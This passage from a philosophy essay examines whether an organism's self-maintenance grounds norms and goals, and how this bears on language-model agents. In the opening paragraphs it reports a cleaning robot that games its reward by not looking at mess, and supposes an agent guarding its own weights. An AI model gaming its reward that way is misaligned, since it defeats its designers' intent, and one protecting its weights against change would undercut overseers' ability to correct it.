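Barandiaran and Almendros also say that these models never detect their own mistakes unless someone prompts them. That is out of date, because a coding agent can now run a program, detect that it fails and correct it without anyone pointing out the error. But better performance doesn't affect their main argument, which is about where the standard comes from.

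Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, says that language models are not self-sustaining because they don't avoid or repair damage to their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond. An agent that protected and repaired its own weights would be harder to exclude on these grounds. Kiefer would probably still exclude it, because he thinks that real motivation depends on physical fluctuations that living things use and digital computers suppress.

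An obvious objection is that this changes the subject from goal-directedness to autonomy. Knowing that a coding agent has no metabolism doesn't help us predict whether it will keep trying to finish a program after its first attempt fails. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can count as agents on theories that define the mind by how it processes information. They also allow "goal" for both machines and people, but reserve "purpose" for people. Barandiaran and Rama similarly accept that an artefact may be goal-directed, but deny that it has purposes of its own.

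So the two sides may agree about what a language-model agent does and disagree only about what makes a goal the system's own. Autonomy is relevant to that question, but some artificial systems don't fit neatly into either category. Kiefer mentions a cleaning robot that avoids looking at messy rooms because it gets a reward when its sensors detect no mess. Its designers wanted clean rooms and didn't intend the robot to look away, and looking away doesn't help the robot maintain itself either. We could say that the designers assigned this goal by accident when they chose the reward, but then an assigned goal can be one that nobody wanted the system to have.

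## Is a condition of survival really a norm?

The fact that an organism will die without something doesn't show that it ought to get it. Many organisms have goals that don't serve survival, but a hungry bacterium looks like a simple case. It will die if it doesn't find sugar, so finding sugar seems to be a success, but this doesn't show that its death would be a failure rather than just something that happened.

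In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality would move from describing what is the case to saying what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives an everyday example. "I've had two Dr Peppers already" only describes what the speaker has drunk, whereas "I shouldn't drink another" concerns the speaker's reasons for acting.

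The organisational approach requires only a standard by which a bacterium's activity can succeed or fail, not an ability to think about reasons, which a bacterium lacks. But the chemistry alone doesn't provide even this standard. The same chemical facts make it true that the bacterium must find sugar if it is to survive and that it must avoid sugar if it is to starve. We also need a reason to count survival as success.

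### The organisational reply

Mossio and colleagues think the reason lies in the way an organism exists. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. An organism's own activity helps to produce the conditions it needs to exist.
2. If the organism stopped behaving in certain ways, it would therefore cease to exist.
3. Its activity therefore matters to the organism itself, and not only to an observer.
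4. Whatever matters to the organism in this way sets the standard for its activity, so its conditions of existence are its norms.

A bacterium's swimming brings in sugar, which keeps the bacterium alive and able to swim. These are claims about causes, which biologists can check. Mossio and colleagues then make a different kind of claim when they conclude that the activity has an "intrinsic relevance" for the system.

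Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, accepts that organisms depend on their own activity but denies that any standard follows directly from this. Rain depends on the sun warming the water on the earth's surface, but nobody concludes that the sun ought to warm it. Defenders of the organisational approach can reply that rain doesn't keep the sun shining, whereas the parts of a cell keep one another in existence. Corti answers that this only adds more causal dependence. If an enzyme helps to maintain a membrane, it doesn't follow that the enzyme ought to do so, and it is unclear why this would change if the membrane also helps to maintain the enzyme.

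The argument may seem to work because people already think of life as good. If it is good for the bacterium to exist, then finding sugar is good for it too. But this assumes a value, and the organisational approach was supposed to derive values from facts about organisation.

The philosopher Justin Garson has suggested the panic attack as an example of a process that helps to keep itself going. Fear can make the heart race, and noticing this can cause more fear. But it would be odd to say that the racing heart ought to prolong the attack. Those who think conditions of survival are norms could reply that a panic attack, unlike a cell, doesn't build and repair its own parts. That is a real difference, but they would still need to explain why building and repairing parts creates a standard when merely keeping a process going does not.

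The selected-effects view has the same problem. Hearts spread in the past because they pumped blood, but it doesn't follow from that fact alone that a heart ought to pump now. Hume's objection therefore gives us no reason to prefer ancestry to present organisation as the source of norms.

Another reply is that maintaining itself is part of what it is to be an organism. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended a general version of this view, on which a thing belongs to a kind by being organised for the right function. For example, a house with a leaking roof is a poor house because giving shelter is part of what makes something a house. This would explain what a bacterium has to do to remain a bacterium, but not why it should remain one. Similarly, a demolished house is no longer a house, but we don't usually think that its bricks have failed.

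### Does a norm need a community?

In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object to the last step of the argument. They accept that a cell's behaviour is rich enough to count as goal-directed, but deny that a cell has norms. They think we can explain what it does by its *dispositions*, its tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. A sugar cube has a disposition to dissolve in water, even if a plastic wrapper keeps it from ever dissolving.

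A norm, they argue, is something that can stop a disposition from taking effect. Their example is Manolo, a heavy smoker who tends to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. When a doctor tells him he is likely to develop a lung disease, he still feels the urge to smoke but stops himself, whereas nobody can correct a bacterium in this way.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues take their main argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil has learned to add, using only numbers below 1,000. The teacher then asks for 1,000 + 2, and the pupil answers 1,004. He explains that he thought the rule was to add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on. All his earlier answers fit this rule as well as they fit ordinary addition. If his own interpretation decided what was correct, he could never make a mistake. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that a norm requires a community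 that can correct its members.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "norm". Heras-Escribano and colleagues allow that conditions of success and failure can exist without norms, but reserve "norm" for standards of correctness that a community shares. Someone who uses the word for any standard by which activity can succeed or fail could accept most of what they say about cells.

However, they also claim that we can't distinguish a cell that fails because of its behaviour from one that fails because its environment is hostile. This seems too strong. If we take survival as the standard, the normative field that Barandiaran and Egbert calculated for their protocell lets us say that a cell swam the right way but still died, or that it survived despite a mistake.

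Appealing to a community may not solve Hume's problem either. People's tendency to correct a pupil who says "1,004" is itself a fact about their dispositions. If one person's tendency to give an answer can't make it correct, we need to know why a thousand people's tendencies can.

*Animal Normativity* (2019) compares two modest accounts of norms in non-human animals, both of which fall between these two positions. One uses the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg's idea of "primitive normativity", roughly a sense that a response is appropriate, without first having to grasp a rule. The other is that some animals can think about how things should be. Either might apply to an untaught chimpanzee, but both seem to require more of a mind than a bacterium has.

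### Where does a circle point?

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, question whether it follows from an organism's self-maintenance that anything matters to it. They compare two theories that describe organisms as circular. Autopoietic theory, as Maturana continued to develop it, does without purposes. The "enactive" approach of Varela, Di Paolo and others holds that an organism's circular organisation gives it a point of view from which some things are good and others bad.

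The circle runs through the environment. What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Villalobos and Ward point out that we can say where an arrow begins and what it points at, but we can't do this for a circle. The sugar, the sensing and the swimming are all parts of the same circle, and the circle doesn't make any of them the target, even though someone watching the bacterium will naturally describe it as aiming at the sugar.

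Supporters of the enactive approach also argue that sugar has value for a bacterium because the bacterium's body makes it respond to some things and not others. Villalobos and Ward reply that many things are selective in this way. The hot water in a mug dissolves material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. A candle flame needs oxygen but not argon, yet we don't conclude that oxygen is valuable to the flame. Villalobos and Ward allow that a circular organisation and a selective body might together produce a purpose, but they ask why the combination would do so if neither does alone.

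This is a good objection to basing purposes on circularity. It is weaker against Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity, because an adaptive bacterium's responses do have a direction, away from the edge of its viability set. But a thermostat's responses also have a direction, and its goal still comes from whoever set it. A defender of adaptivity would have to say that direction and self-maintenance together make survival matter to the bacterium, which is close to the claim that Villalobos and Ward want explained. They don't rule out justifying purposes on other grounds.

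### Avoiding death and living well

If the organisational argument succeeds, staying alive is a norm for every organism. Barrett points out in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that this norm is purely negative. It counts against states that lead to death but doesn't rank the many ways of staying alive.

In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell model, the amount of A in the cell settles at about 7.6 if the food level stays at 1.4, and at about 12.2 if it stays at 2. The second cell has much more of everything it is made of, but both are in the viable region, and neither has anything to correct under the normative field. Similarly, someone who plays the violin every evening and someone who stares at a wall every evening may be equally viable.

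Barrett doubts that a norm of survival can account for creativity, enjoyment or growth. On his reading of Di Paolo, an organism that has been disturbed aims only to restore itself. It may end up with a better organisation, but only by luck. Barrett thinks the enactive approach may also need positive norms, but that these are hard to reconcile with its view that an organism's norms come from maintaining its own identity.

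We could rank the viable states by a measure of safety such as expected lifetime. This would make norms a matter of degree, but the best life would then be the most cautious one. The violinist might have to give up playing if travelling to concerts were slightly dangerous.

### Following a norm by proxy

Having a norm is also different from following it. Deadly levels of radiation are bad for people by any standard based on survival, but we can't sense them, so we may walk into them.

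Three models each include part of what norm-following seems to require. In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, the metabolism determines the norm, but they had to add the food-seeking behaviour separately.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami discuss a model from physics in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*. When researchers apply a high voltage to metal beads in a shallow dish of oil, the beads join into branching trees. The trees repair themselves after damage, change shape to get around obstacles, and sweep back and forth, collecting electric charge from the surface of the oil. They tend to move into arrangements that dissipate energy faster, which usually also helps preserve them. But the experimenters supply the voltage, the oil and the dish, so it isn't clear that a tree is an individual following a norm of its own.

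The autogen is Deacon and García-Valdecasas's hypothetical self-repairing particle. Its two processes keep each other from running down, so the conditions for its persistence come partly from inside it. But it does little except close up again after it breaks, and it can't move toward better surroundings.

| Model | Where the norm would come from | How the system responds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
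| Protocell | Its metabolism | Swims toward food | A link between its metabolism and its swimming |
| Bead trees | The persistence of the tree | Move toward faster dissipation | Control over the conditions that make this helpful |
| Autogen | Two processes that sustain each other | Rebuilds itself after damage | A response to finer differences between better and worse |

Comparing these models suggests that an organism could follow a norm by using a *proxy*, a quantity that it already responds to and that usually rises as its prospects of survival improve. It then wouldn't have to detect how good each state was for its survival. For the protocell, the proxy is the concentration of food. For the bead trees, it is the rate at which they dissipate energy. The organism would be following its own norm only if the response were part of how it maintains itself and depended partly on its own state.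 A bacterium that searched for sugar only when its energy was low would come closer to this than the protocell does.

Proxies would also explain some mistakes. A bacterium might swim toward a useless chemical that its sensors can't distinguish from sugar. It would be following its proxy correctly but moving away from what it needed.

This is a plausible account of how something without a mind could follow a norm, but it doesn't answer Hume. Sugar concentration is a proxy for success only if survival already counts as success. The account may also reintroduce evolutionary history, because the obvious explanation for why bacteria follow sugar and not some useless chemical is that those that followed sugar left more descendants.

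### Does a norm cause anything?

Even if organisms have norms, the norms might not affect what the organisms do. Froese and colleagues borrow an example in which a man called Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, while a complex process in his brain also triggers the climb. If the physical process is enough to cause the climb, his desire seems to play no part in causing it. Philosophers call this the *causal exclusion* problem, and it arises for a bacterium's goals as well as for a person's desires.

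Froese and colleagues propose a test they call the Participation Criterion. It requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't, and that physiology doesn't already explain the difference. They think the bead trees and the autogen both fail. Chemistry completely determines what the autogen does, for example, so describing it as goal-directed doesn't change any prediction.

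Their own proposal, *irruption theory*, starts from three assumptions:

- An agent's motivations make a difference to the physical processes behind its behaviour.
- We can't measure how they do so.
- Those physical processes don't completely determine the behaviour.

It would follow that we can detect the effect of a goal only indirectly, as changes in the body that its physical state doesn't fully predict. Froese and colleagues call these changes "irruptions" and suggest measuring them as a temporary rise in the rate at which a process produces Shannon entropy. The body would then amplify these small disturbances and, because of how it is organised, turn them into suitable behaviour. They describe these suggestions as speculative.

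A rise in unpredictability wouldn't be enough to show that a goal was influencing behavior. Suppose a bacterium can travel in eight directions. While it keeps going straight, its next direction has an entropy of zero. When it loses the trail of sugar and picks a new direction at random, the entropy rises to 3 bits. But the chemistry of its sensors can explain this rise. Froese and colleagues would exclude such cases, because they are looking for changes that physiology doesn't explain. Those changes, though, would be very hard to tell apart from thermal noise or the effects of something nobody had measured.

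Randomness also has no direction, so the same burst of noise could come before a turn toward the sugar or away from it. If the bacterium usually turns the right way because of its organisation, then the organisation seems to explain what the goal was supposed to explain.

A simpler answer is that norms and meanings don't need any causal power beyond that of ordinary physical things. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test works on this basis. For the food-storing birds, it changes only whether each bird's memory matches its forest. That match explains why a bird finds food, though it exerts no force of its own. Similarly, a key opens a lock because it fits, but the only force involved is metal pressing on metal.

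Froese and colleagues would say that this leaves the goal itself with no causal role. That seems acceptable for a bacterium, because we can explain how it reaches the sugar and why the sugar keeps it alive. It is harder to accept for Sid, who feels that he is climbing because he wants to. But any theory of how minds fit into the physical world faces this problem, not only theories that base goals on survival.

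### A more modest account

If the critics are right, supporters of the organisational approach could stop trying to derive norms from facts and instead, as Corti suggests, stipulate a connection between organisation and norms. They could define a biological norm as a condition of an organism's self-maintenance, and justify the definition by how much it helps to explain. A bacterium that swam away from sugar would then be failing by definition, without anyone having to show that it ought to live.

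On this view, biologists would still have to discover which chemicals a bacterium needs and how long it can go without them, since neither follows from a definition. They could still study malfunction, as Barandiaran does, by asking whether a part is doing what the organism needs at the time. They could also say that a tapeworm is doing well inside a dog without implying that the tapeworm or anyone else has a reason to want it there.

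But the organism would no longer determine which definition we used. Someone who studied salmon might prefer to define norms by reproduction, so that a fish that died after spawning would have succeeded. Under a definition based on survival, the same fish would have failed, though the facts of its biology would be the same. We would have to choose between the definitions according to which was more useful for the question at hand.
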